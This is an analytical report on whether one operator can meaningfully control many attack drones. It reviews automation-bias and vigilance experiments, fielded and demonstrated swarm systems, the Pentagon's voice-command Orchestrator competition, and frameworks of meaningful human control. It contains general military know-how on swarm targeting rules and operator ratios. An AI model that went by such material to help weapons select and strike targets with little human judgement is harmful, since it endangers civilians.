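Requiring an operator to explicitly approve software's suggestions doesn't guarantee that the operator checks them, especially when they arrive quickly. In a 2010 experiment described by Porat and colleagues, Cummings and others varied how often software proposed new plans to a person supervising a group of uncrewed vehicles. Rapid replanning could increase the operator's workload so much that the whole system performed worse.

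Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 26 students recordings of simulated search missions with several drones. The drones' software gave reasons for its actions, which designers often hope will help operators catch mistakes, but some of the reasons were wrong. In one recording, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. When several events happened at once, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or verify all of them, although they were taking a course on drone software.

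Agrawal and Cleland-Huang responded by showing the detailed explanation only when the software's confidence was low. This is sensible in a search, because it saves the operator's attention for doubtful cases. In an attack it could be dangerous, because recognition software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If it confidently mistook a civilian for a soldier, the operator would not see the detailed explanation.

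Experience with AI affects how far people trust it, but the relationship is not linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Half a day's training on terminal guidance might therefore leave a soldier with the level of knowledge at which people are most prone to automation bias. However, the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

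Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested cadets at the United States Military Academy for both automation bias and algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine's advice too readily). Aversion also matters because an operator who ignores a correct warning that a vehicle is an ambulance makes as bad a mistake as one who accepts a wrong label.

More training alone is unlikely to solve the problem of automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. A drone operator with far less training and a small screen is probably no less susceptible.

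### When little happens

Operators can also fail because they have too little to do. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth simulated watching a radar screen by asking people to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment closer to drone supervision. Participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time. The second-best performer scored only 1 per cent below the best despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session, and did well by looking back at the screen regularly.

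Checking in regularly works if a vehicle can wait a few minutes for help, but it is much less useful for a human on the loop who has 15 or 30 seconds to veto an attack. An operator who is distracted half the time will be looking elsewhere at the start of about half of those periods. An alarm can bring their attention back, but they still need some of the remaining seconds to work out what the drone has found.

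The OFFSET trials provide no evidence on boredom, because none of the scores fell in the range for too little work. Conditions in the *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* were closer to a quiet shift. In hour-long sessions, pilots supervised simulated delivery drones operated by the company Wing, first with 25 to 30 in the air and later with 80 to 100. Overall workload mostly stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets, while awareness was good to very good. According to the report, these results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot's performance worse.

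That claim is too strong. Every pilot did the busier session second, after an hour's practice, and the eye-tracking data for that session came from only six people. Finding no significant difference in such a small group is weak evidence that there is none. The drones were also highly automated, and the pilots mainly decided whether to pause operations because of weather or other aircraft.

The sessions probably show little about inattention, because the pilots had regular reminders that an operator waiting through a night for a target does not get. In every ten-minute block, the pilots answered two sets of questions about workload and three about the situation. They also knew roughly when to expect a weather update.

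### New displays and language-model assistants

Experiments from 2026 suggest that better displays help only up to a certain number of drones. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site in front of them. The pilots supervised simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones. They kept track of the situation with 5 to 10 drones, but with more, their mental load rose and they mostly waited for the system to report a problem.

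An earlier version of the display zoomed in on whichever drone the pilot selected and followed it. Pilots could take control more quickly, but they complained that they lost sight of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues made the zoom gentler. Someone checking a target has the same difficulty, because looking more closely at one picture means knowing less about the other drones.

Operators can receive some information through touch. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual cues with haptic ones, which a person feels, as people monitored autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft for hazards. In questionnaires, participants reported that haptic cues improved their awareness without increasing workload, whether alone or combined with visual cues. These self-reports don't establish that participants knew more about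 the situation. A haptic cue can alert an operator that a drone needs attention, but the operator still has to look at the picture to decide about a target.

The number of drones can also change during a mission, as it normally does with loitering munitions, because each successful attack removes one. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the workload.

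When the number of drones fell by two between clips, people tended to report a higher workload than if they had been watching the smaller number all along, and after a small increase they tended to report a lower one. These effects on workload disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy then got worse after an increase and better after a decrease. An operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones may therefore do worse at first than one who has had the same number from the start. The participants were members of the public watching short clips online, so the size of these effects in a real control room is unknown.

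Language models could remove much of the work of giving orders. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator types one sentence, such as a request to check whether any houses are on fire. The system writes the mission, sends out the drones and returns the places where it found something, with camera frames as evidence. Its developers tested it with one to five drones and derived a simple rule for estimating how long a mission takes, which helps the operator choose how many drones to send.

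No operators took part in the tests, so the effect on workload and awareness is still unknown. The camera frames should make false alarms easier to reject, but they help less with what the system has missed. An operator who receives a picture of an armed man won't necessarily learn about the family in the next room.

### Vehicles managed and decisions made

These experiments mostly measured how many vehicles operators could manage, how busy they were and whether they finished their tasks. An attack also requires correct decisions about whom to strike, and an operator can do well on all three measures while making those decisions badly. For example, an operator who immediately approves every target keeps their workload low and completes the mission quickly.

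An operator can score well on correct decisions without checking any of the advice. For half of the participants in Ruff's experiment, the advice was wrong 5 per cent of the time. An operator who accepted all of it would be right 95 per cent of the time but would approve every wrong suggestion. The useful measure is the share of wrong suggestions that people catch. Ruff and colleagues recorded this, which makes their small experiment more relevant to target approval than the much larger OFFSET trials.

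Measuring accurately how often operators approve wrong targets takes many trials. If operators reject 30 wrong targets out of 30, the true approval rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Showing with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 wrong targets, all of them rejected. A dozen participants could each judge 25 of these, so cost does not prevent such an experiment.

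A proper test would show operators video of soldiers, civilians and people trying to surrender, with software that sometimes labels them wrongly. It would vary the number of drones and the time available, and count wrongful approvals separately from missed targets. None of the experiments described here did all of this, so the figures of 12 missiles and 100 robots are poor grounds for letting one person approve attacks by that many drones. The evidence for giving an operator a second drone is strongest when both drones' cameras point at the same target.

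## How one operator directs several attack drones

When one operator directs several attack drones, software handles the work that increases with each added drone, such as planning routes, keeping the aircraft apart and dividing up the targets. The operator still sets the task. Systems differ in whether the operator also looks at each target before the attack, and manufacturers are often vague about this.

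### From a task to a strike

An operator can set a task by marking an area on a map, selecting objects in the video, or typing or speaking an order. Tasks can include searching an area, investigating a track or acting as a decoy, according to Richard Drake's guest commentary for RUSI. Gosselin-Malo's *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (2025) reports that a single operator can use a mobile phone to assign tasks to one or more surveillance swarms made by the Swedish company Saab.

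The software then works out which drone should do what. Fink and Westlake (2026), who both develop such systems, describe in *NATO Drones* software that compares the drones' locations, payloads and chances of survival. It might, for example, match a drone carrying small bombs to a trench and one with a larger charge to a vehicle.

In flight, the drones exchange their positions, condition and targets by radio. This stops them colliding and lets one drone take over the target of another that is shot down. With Nemyx, the swarm software of the US-German company Auterion, each drone runs its own copy of the program, according to iHLS's *How Small Drones Are Learning to Strike Together*, so the others can reorganise if one is lost.

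Sharing data gets harder as the group grows. If every drone sends one update to each of the others, three drones send 6 messages, 25 send 600 and 100 send 9,900. Broadcasting to the whole group cuts the number, but drones out of range need others to relay the message. The Ukrainian company Swarmer found that its drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, according to *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Some Ukrainian analysts cited in The Straits Times thought in March 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because these networks are hard to enlarge.

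Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight. Each drone's wing colour shows its place in the order of attack. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and the drones behind it may follow.

When several drones look for targets, the software needs a rule for combining their reports. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* points out that engineers and commanders choose this rule long before the flight. Suppose three drones look at the same vehicle. Each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a civilian car for a military vehicle, and a 90 per cent chance of recognising a military vehicle.

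| Rule for proposing a target | Chance of proposing the civilian car | Chance of proposing the military vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| One drone is enough | 14% | 99.9% |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% | 73% |

These figures are calculated as if the drones made mistakes independently. Drones with the same software and a similar view will often make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

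The Russian state corporation Rostec has described a system that most closely matches the first row. The first drone to detect a target passes that target to the rest of the group, which then strike simultaneously, according to Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026). Unless a person intervenes, one drone's mistake could send the whole group to the wrong place.

### Swarms, salvos and switching

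Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) uses "swarm" only for autonomous systems that perform a common mission with limited human control, though people use the word for almost any large group of drones. Drones in a swarm exchange information and redistribute targets after losses. A hundred drones flying pre-programmed routes at the same time are a large salvo, as are most of Russia's mass Shahed attacks. Drones can also follow a synchronised plan without communicating, which may look like a swarm from the ground.

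One operator can also run several drones that do not cooperate with each other, by switching between them. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, assigns up to five to one pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Targets can be 35 to 60 km from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. Software plans the routes, and the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike.

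If "a few minutes" means five, each bomber is away for about 55 minutes and needs the pilot for five of them. Five bombers then take up about 45 per cent of the pilot's time, well below the 70 per cent at which performance tends to drop. This works only if the bombers arrive one after another. If all five arrived together, the last would wait 20 minutes.

RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary by research fellow Robert Tollast, describes current technology as "Single Operator, Multi-Platform". Tollast writes that live-fire trials have demonstrated swarms to an extent, but that Ukraine has not used them on any meaningful scale. His term is useful because it describes the staffing without implying that the drones cooperate, so it covers both Nemyx and the pilot switching between five bombers.

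The two articles differ over Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine used 117 FPV drones hidden deep inside Russia to attack strategic bombers on 1 June 2025. Tollast calls the attack swarm-like because it involved machine vision and autopilot software. Militarnyi attributes its success to 18 months of preparation and says the drones did not act as a group. Militarnyi's description is more accurate, since machine vision can help each drone hit its own target without the drones coordinating with each other.

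### Three patterns of target approval

The operator can handle targets **one by one**, checking each and approving the attack on it before turning to the next. The pilots of Lasar's Group appear to work this way, because they line up each strike themselves.

In a **batch attack**, the operator selects several targets, then releases the attack on all of them. The operator can check each target as carefully as before, but the early checks go out of date. If each of ten targets takes 30 seconds to check, the first check is four and a half minutes old when the operator finishes the tenth.

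The operator can approve an area or a class of target in advance, such as any tank in a particular wood during the next 20 minutes. The software then picks the individual targets, which the operator may never see. This removes the queue of approval requests that limited one operator to fewer than ten drones in the earlier calculation. The number of drones one operator can direct then depends mainly on the network and the supply of drones, though whether such approval is acceptable is a separate question.

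Nemyx fits the batch pattern best. Auterion said that in a January 2026 test one person designated the targets and left the details to the software, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). At an exercise in Hawaii, an operator marked four vehicles in the video and the drones then engaged them independently, according to Rozouvan's *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*.

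However, the narrator of the Pentagon's video of the January test said the "leader drone will identify what needs to be hit", which would give the software a much larger role in choosing targets than Auterion described. Both statements could be true if the leader drone proposed targets and the operator then selected them, but neither account mentions such a step.

Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said that the operator designates a search area and commands the drones to attack once the target is located. This could mean that the operator approves the attack before the search begins or approves a particular target after the drones have found it.

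The Straits Times' article supports the second reading, because it describes the operator finding the target with a scout drone before the bombers attack automatically. Fink and Westlake also describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports Swarmer's assurance that human operators must authorise any attack, but a company could truthfully say this of all three patterns, so it does little to show which one Swarmer uses.

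Pasika ("apiary"), made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets FPV drones find their own way to an area and circle there until they receive an order to strike. The operator identifies the targets and does not approve strikes in advance. The drones could receive their orders one at a time or as a batch.

### What Ukraine uses at the front

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), the most recent official account, describes software for controlling a group of cargo drones. The operator marks an area on the map, and the software calculates routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. Lasar's Group flies its bombers in a similar way.

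The ministry says the Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of using the system. It does not give the number of deliveries or the number of drones per operator, or say whether the battalion also received more drones. The software probably helped, but it is unclear how much. Delivering food or ammunition also involves no target approval, so the result is weak evidence of how many attack drones one person could run.

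Ukrainian forces have used Swarmer's software to direct drone attacks. A typical mission uses three large quadcopters, one to scout and two to bomb. Drones of this type can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench. A Ukrainian officer said in September 2025 that his unit had used the system more than 100 times. Other units had launched up to eight drones at once, and the company had tested the software with 25 drones. Ukrainian forces had first used it about a year earlier, to lay mines.

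These missions need three people (a mission planner, a navigator and a drone operator) instead of nine. Kupriienko gave the same figures in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025). The comparison is plausible, since three ordinary FPV crews of three would total nine people. The operator ratio is 1:3 if only the drone operator commands the drones, but the crew still has one person per drone.

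Kupriienko also told Defense One that Ukrainians had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software. A year later, Fink and Westlake put the total at more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. If both totals count the same thing, use slowed from roughly 4,000 missions a month to about 2,500, though the totals are rounded. Neither total shows how many missions had one operator directing several drones, so they are poor evidence of how common this is.

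The best testimony about Pasika comes from an operator in the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, who said it had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. This makes sense, because drones already circling nearby can attack much sooner than drones that pilots have to fly in one at a time. But it is one soldier's judgement, with no count of hits or misses.

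Sine Engineering sees more demand for autonomy in reconnaissance than in attack. Its chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, told journalists that reconnaissance accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of the current need. A drone can fly itself to an observation point, work there for 30 to 40 minutes and return. The pilot only turns the camera, so one person can run several drones.

Claims about much larger swarms in combat are weaker. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front, which reached 20 km deep and helped Ukrainian troops advance. The Straits Times article suggests that swarms may have played a role, but several hundred pilots flying one drone each could have carried out the same attack. It also says that Israel used the first combat drone swarm, in Gaza in 2021, to track down groups firing rockets, although it is unclear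 how those drones communicated.

According to the Polish technology site CHIP, Auterion expected the first combat use of Nemyx, in Ukraine, within months of the January 2026 test. Rozouvan (2026), in *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability*, reported that in April Auterion's joint venture with the Ukrainian company Airlogix was planning to build several thousand Nemyx-capable drones a year, initially only for Ukraine. These plans do not establish that anyone has used Nemyx swarms in combat.

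None of these accounts gives a hit rate for attacks under one-to-many control, or the number of times the drones attacked the wrong target. CSIS's success rate of 70 to 80 per cent is for drones with autonomous navigation in general, and it would be a mistake to apply it to groups. Militarnyi concluded in August 2026 that neither side had achieved autonomous coordination at scale. For *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026) spoke to Swarmer and reviewed several other interviews. She found clear progress, but nobody willing to predict when the change would be complete.

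### Demonstrations and manufacturers' claims

In the January 2026 test of Nemyx at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida, one operator commanded three attack drones, which destroyed three targets with live warheads, according to Auterion (2026). The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and terminal guidance.

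Three hits on simulated tanks are too few to prove that swarm tactics were "operational, not theoretical", as Auterion said they did. Drones that hit only 37 per cent of the time would score three out of three about one time in twenty. Auterion has also demonstrated a 20-drone swarm in Hawaii and a ten-drone group in Munich, made up of eight FPV attack drones and two fixed-wing observation drones. The company's claim that Nemyx can support hundreds of drones is based on the system's design, not a test.

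Nemyx has a safety function that lets commanders arm or disarm the whole swarm instantly. It also keeps each drone going towards its assigned objective if communications fail completely. These features conflict because a drone that has lost contact cannot receive an order to disarm. Another drone might be able to relay the order, but heavy jamming could block the relay too.

Rostec claims that one operator can control up to ten Supercam drones. It says an onboard neural network can work out the order of attack without the operator and choose which drone will check the damage. These claims come from the developers and were published by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Sputnik did not mention whether or when a person approves the target.

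SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes a larger system, China's Atlas, in which one vehicle launches 48 fixed-wing drones and a separate command vehicle can manage up to 96, the load of two launchers. In footage from the state broadcaster CCTV, the system identified which of three similar-looking targets was a command vehicle and sent drones to hit it. CCTV presented one person as controlling the fleet. All of this comes from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts, and SlashGear does not describe that person approving the attack.

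On 12 November 2026 the U.S. Army launched 18 attack drones from an uncrewed ground vehicle at the Grafenwöhr range in Germany, in what it called an autonomous attack on a practice target. The Army did not disclose how the operator and the software divided the work, according to 24 Kanal's *Американский наземный робот запустил рой из 18 дронов-камикадзе* ("American ground robot launched a swarm of 18 kamikaze drones"). The demonstration therefore can't be used to establish an operator ratio.

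Swarm Defense Technologies, an American company, has shown 1,000 drones flying under one operator, the highest ratio so far. According to OBOZ.UA's *В США показали концепцию воздушного щита из 1000 дронов* ("US shows concept of an air shield of 1,000 drones"), the drones can take off, fly in formation and land without colliding. The company wants to use them as a barrier against aerial threats, but they cannot yet intercept anything. An operator who has no decisions to make during the flight may have less work with 1,000 drones than with two that are looking for targets.

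The same caution applies to Tollast's comparison with a 2007 study, which predicted that nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. He says a person can now control 100. His claim is fair for moving vehicles, as the OFFSET trials showed, but not for checking targets.

| System | Drones per operator | Status | Source of the number | How a person approves targets |
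|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasar's Group bombers | Up to 5 | In use | Ukrainian press | One by one |
| Ukraine's multi-drone control | Not given | In use for cargo | No number given | No targets involved |
| Swarmer | Usually 3, up to 8 | In combat | Manufacturer and a Ukrainian officer | Accounts differ |
| Pasika | Not given | In combat | No number given | Operator identifies the targets; singly or as a batch is unclear |
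| Nemyx | 3 in the live-fire test | Demonstrated | Manufacturer | As a batch, by the manufacturer's account |
| Supercam | Up to 10 | Tested | Manufacturer, through state media | Not stated |
| Atlas | Up to 96 per command vehicle | Demonstrated | State media | Not stated |

### The Pentagon's Orchestrator

The Pentagon wants software that can direct air, land and water vehicles from any manufacturer. An earlier Navy project called SWARM used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another called LOCUST used choreographed ones, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026).

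The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, launched a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator on 13 January 2026. DIU, the U.S. Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on fielding large numbers of drones, offered up to $100 million in prizes (DIU, 2026). The Orchestrator must turn a commander's spoken, written or touch input into instructions for the vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the group, said people should be able to command in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

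The competition's rounds get progressively harder, and a company that fails one is eliminated. Companies had 12 days to apply, and the rounds were scheduled to take about six months. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports five phases, which begin with software development and later include finding and engaging targets.

AI companies have differed on how much of the work on drone swarms they will do. OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or have authority over targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the whole project. Google submitted one of the successful entries but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics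 review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 the U.S. Department of War announced that the programme had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Evaluators had tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload. The department will publish the results when the competition ends, ExecutiveGov reports. The competition was originally due to end in the summer, so it appears to have overrun. Until the results come out, outsiders cannot tell how many vehicles one person managed or how much the workload fell.

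Fury, made by the American company Scout AI, is one example of such software. It takes a plain-language order, gives each vehicle its own task and changes the plan as the situation develops. It also enforces fleet-wide limits, such as timing, priorities and who has authority for what, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarm control*. NextGen Defense describes company footage in which Fury confirms its orders, sends ground vehicles to hidden positions and launches drones from them. One drone attacks the target while another watches and produces a report.

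### When a sentence becomes a set of tasks

One sample order in the Pentagon's guidance for the competition tells vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To carry this out, the software needs to establish which vehicles the order applies to, where the line is and what counts as a threat. The order also leaves out what the vehicles should do if a threat crosses the line, such as report it, follow it or attack it.

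A soldier who received this order would know some of the answers from the situation and could ask about the rest. Software can request clarification too, but Breaking Defense describes the aim as an orchestrator that adapts its plan without stopping to request new instructions. Enemy jamming may also block such requests. In either case, the software has to supply the missing details itself.

"Threat" is the most dangerous word in the order because the software might interpret it as any vehicle. If the drones have permission to attack, they would then target a family driving across the line. Officials want to limit generative AI to translating commands, according to The Decoder, but translation can still determine whom the drones attack if the order describes the targets in words. The limit is much more effective if the operator has to point to each target separately.

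Speech recognition adds errors, especially in battle noise. If the software misunderstands one order in 100 and the operator gives 60 orders on a mission, there is a 45 per cent chance of at least one misunderstanding. A misheard order to a group can send every drone in it to the wrong place, while a mistake by the pilot of a single FPV drone normally affects only that drone.

If the software repeated an order back, the operator could catch misheard words but would not learn whether the software applied a word such as "threat" to the things the operator meant. It would be safer for the software to show its interpretation on the map before the drones move, including the vehicles involved, the boundary and what will happen if something crosses it. The software could also treat every general order as permission to search but not to attack. Both precautions take time, which reduces the advantage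 of giving orders by voice.

Even if the system interprets an order correctly, the order may not reach every drone. Suppose an operator tells ten drones to stop and three are out of contact. If the screen shows only that the system has accepted the order, the operator will believe that all ten have stopped. To prevent such "false assumptions of control", the Pentagon's guidance requires a realistic picture of communications and autonomous behaviour. For an order to stop an attack, the display must therefore show which drones have acknowledged it.

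### The military case for more drones per operator

The simplest argument for having each operator control more drones is the shortage of pilots. Tollast says the British Army has several hundred trained tactical drone operators, while Ukraine trained 5,000 in the previous year. Drake says training one operator for a traditional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks. Drones also need new software, sensors or radios every 6 to 12 weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures, and each update can require more training. Ukraine usually assigns a soldier to each drone, and an army that cannot spare that many people will struggle to do the same.

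Higher ratios would also let a small force attack with many drones at once. Tollast argues that dozens arriving together could quickly use up the interceptors of Arena, a Russian system that protects tanks by shooting down incoming weapons. For long-range attacks, one operator with a mission-planning app could direct tens of fixed-wing drones and spend less time planning. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* bases the official argument on adversaries' combined production of millions of uncrewed systems a year.

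Drones in a group can also take different roles. Drake suggests using one drone to find a target, another to confirm it, a third to strike and a fourth to jam or act as a decoy. Getting a second view of the target is a better argument for one-to-many control than simply having more drones, but only if the operator has time to look at both pictures.

Drake also argues that fewer operators would have to work near the front. They would produce fewer radio signals for the enemy to find, and could spread out and move more often. But each remaining operator becomes a more valuable target, since killing one could stop an attack by ten drones.

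Letting one operator direct several drones does not cut the number of people needed in proportion, because people still have to prepare and launch every drone, which is dangerous. Automating the launch may not reduce staffing either. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade warned that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and requires more people.

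Drones that can work in a swarm also cost more. Chulyk estimates that a drone that finds and hits a target by itself costs $2,000 to $3,000, according to Euromaidan Press. A night FPV drone that has lock-on but still needs a pilot costs about $700. The more expensive drone therefore has to replace three or four cheaper ones to be worth buying on cost alone. Sine Engineering says one can replace up to ten simpler drones on hard missions. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law would rather add lock-on to cheap drones, which he says makes them two to four times as effective. Both companies sell what they recommend. An army with plenty of money but few pilots could still reasonably choose the more expensive drone.

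One-to-many control helps most when flying takes up most of the pilot's time and targets appear one at a time, as on the long routes of Lasar's Group. In a massed assault, many drones need decisions within the same minute, so an operator can keep them all busy only by checking targets very quickly, approving them as a batch or approving them in advance.

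## Whether the operator still has meaningful human control

When an operator approves targets within a few seconds, in batches, or in advance, a person still orders the attack. Many critics of autonomous weapons think this is not enough and that people need "meaningful human control" over attacks. The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook wants to require meaningful human control over all weapons, but calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" until somebody defines it further.

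### What control requires

Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase in April 2013 while criticising British policy. The government had promised that weapons would always be under human control. Its military doctrine, however, called it "only a small technical step" to let an uncrewed aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and said this could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that a person always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so almost any weapon could count as being under "human control". The group proposed three requirements:

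- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the aim of the mission and the effects of the weapon.
- **Action.** A person has to start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the result.

These requirements apply to each attack. Article 36 accepted that one attack could include several targets, but it thought control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed timely consideration of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. The group was writing about autonomous weapons, but the same reasoning applies to one person approving attacks by many drones.

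A person can be in the loop and take the action that fires a weapon without having meaningful control over it. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and has no other information.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and depends entirely on sensors and computers. They think this pilot has meaningful control, because the pilot knows how the missile behaves and judges whether the shot is lawful. They drew three components of meaningful control from such cases: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful;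 and designers, testers and trainers have made sure that operators can control the weapon effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre rejected a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), under which a commander needs "full" awareness of the target area and a means of quickly calling off the attack. They argued that soldiers have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a catapult stone can't be called back. They are right about awareness, since a standard that no army has ever met is not much use. Their argument about calling off attacks is less convincing, because little can change in the seconds before a stone lands, whereas a drone may search for 20 minutes. Article 36 (2016) more sensibly says that people may need to be able to intervene if a weapon operates for a long time.

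ICRAC's chair, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, kept the stricter standard. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) also ranks five ways of dividing the work between a person and software.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
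| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects the target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's verdict on Level 3 is surprising because the weapon has a human in the loop. He bases it on the difference between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they suppress doubt and quickly construct an explanation from whatever they can see. An observer may mistake muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or think a man firing a gun is hostile before noticing the wolf attacking his goats. Sharkey also cites a study by Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators who approved the computer's choices became significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong.

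This is a good reason to worry about Level 3, but not to rule it out completely. An operator with five minutes to study one suggested target is in a better position than an operator with ten seconds to choose from a list of twenty, even though the list counts as Level 2. In a later ICRAC report, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) revise Sharkey's levels and match the level of control to how the weapon is used, which seems more practical.

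Philosophers have approached the question through theories of moral responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the whole system, including its operators, responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. If children are near the target, the system should lead the operator to believe so, and that belief should change if they leave. If their presence is a reason to stop the attack, the attack should stop.

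A system can give correct answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. It did well on the photographs available, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An operator who approves every suggestion has the same problem, because the approval depends on what the software suggests, whatever the target is.

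Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for what it does. This person need not be in control at the last moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for it because they had decided to drink and drive.

Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a drone for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, and is guilty because they are met. Meaningful human control would therefore not have prevented the strikes on Ukrainian civilians that UN monitors thought may have been deliberate.

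### Four working tests

These accounts overlap enough to provide four tests for a particular attack.

| Test | What to ask | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does the person approving the attack know enough about the target, its surroundings and the weapon? | Article 36; Horowitz and Scharre |
| Time | Can that person think before deciding, and will the information still be correct when the weapon hits? | Sharkey; Article 36 |
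| Power to intervene | Can someone refuse the attack, and stop it later if the facts change? | Sharkey; the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
| Responsibility | Is there a particular person who understood the weapon, had a real choice and can fairly answer for the result? | Article 36; the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |

Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. Extra time doesn't help an operator whose screen is blank, and even an operator who sees everything lacks control without a way to refuse the attack. Being able to stop an attack after approving it matters less when the weapon hits within a few seconds, because the situation has less time to change.

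Under the tracking condition, approval is nominal if the operator would have given it regardless of what the picture showed. The share of wrong suggestions that operators catch is therefore a better indicator of control than how attentive they look or whether the log contains an approval click for every strike.

### The argument that high ratios erode control

The argument against giving one person many attack drones has three premises:

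1. Meaningful human control requires a human judgement about each attack.
2. That judgement takes time.
3. The time available for each attack falls as the number of drones per operator rises.

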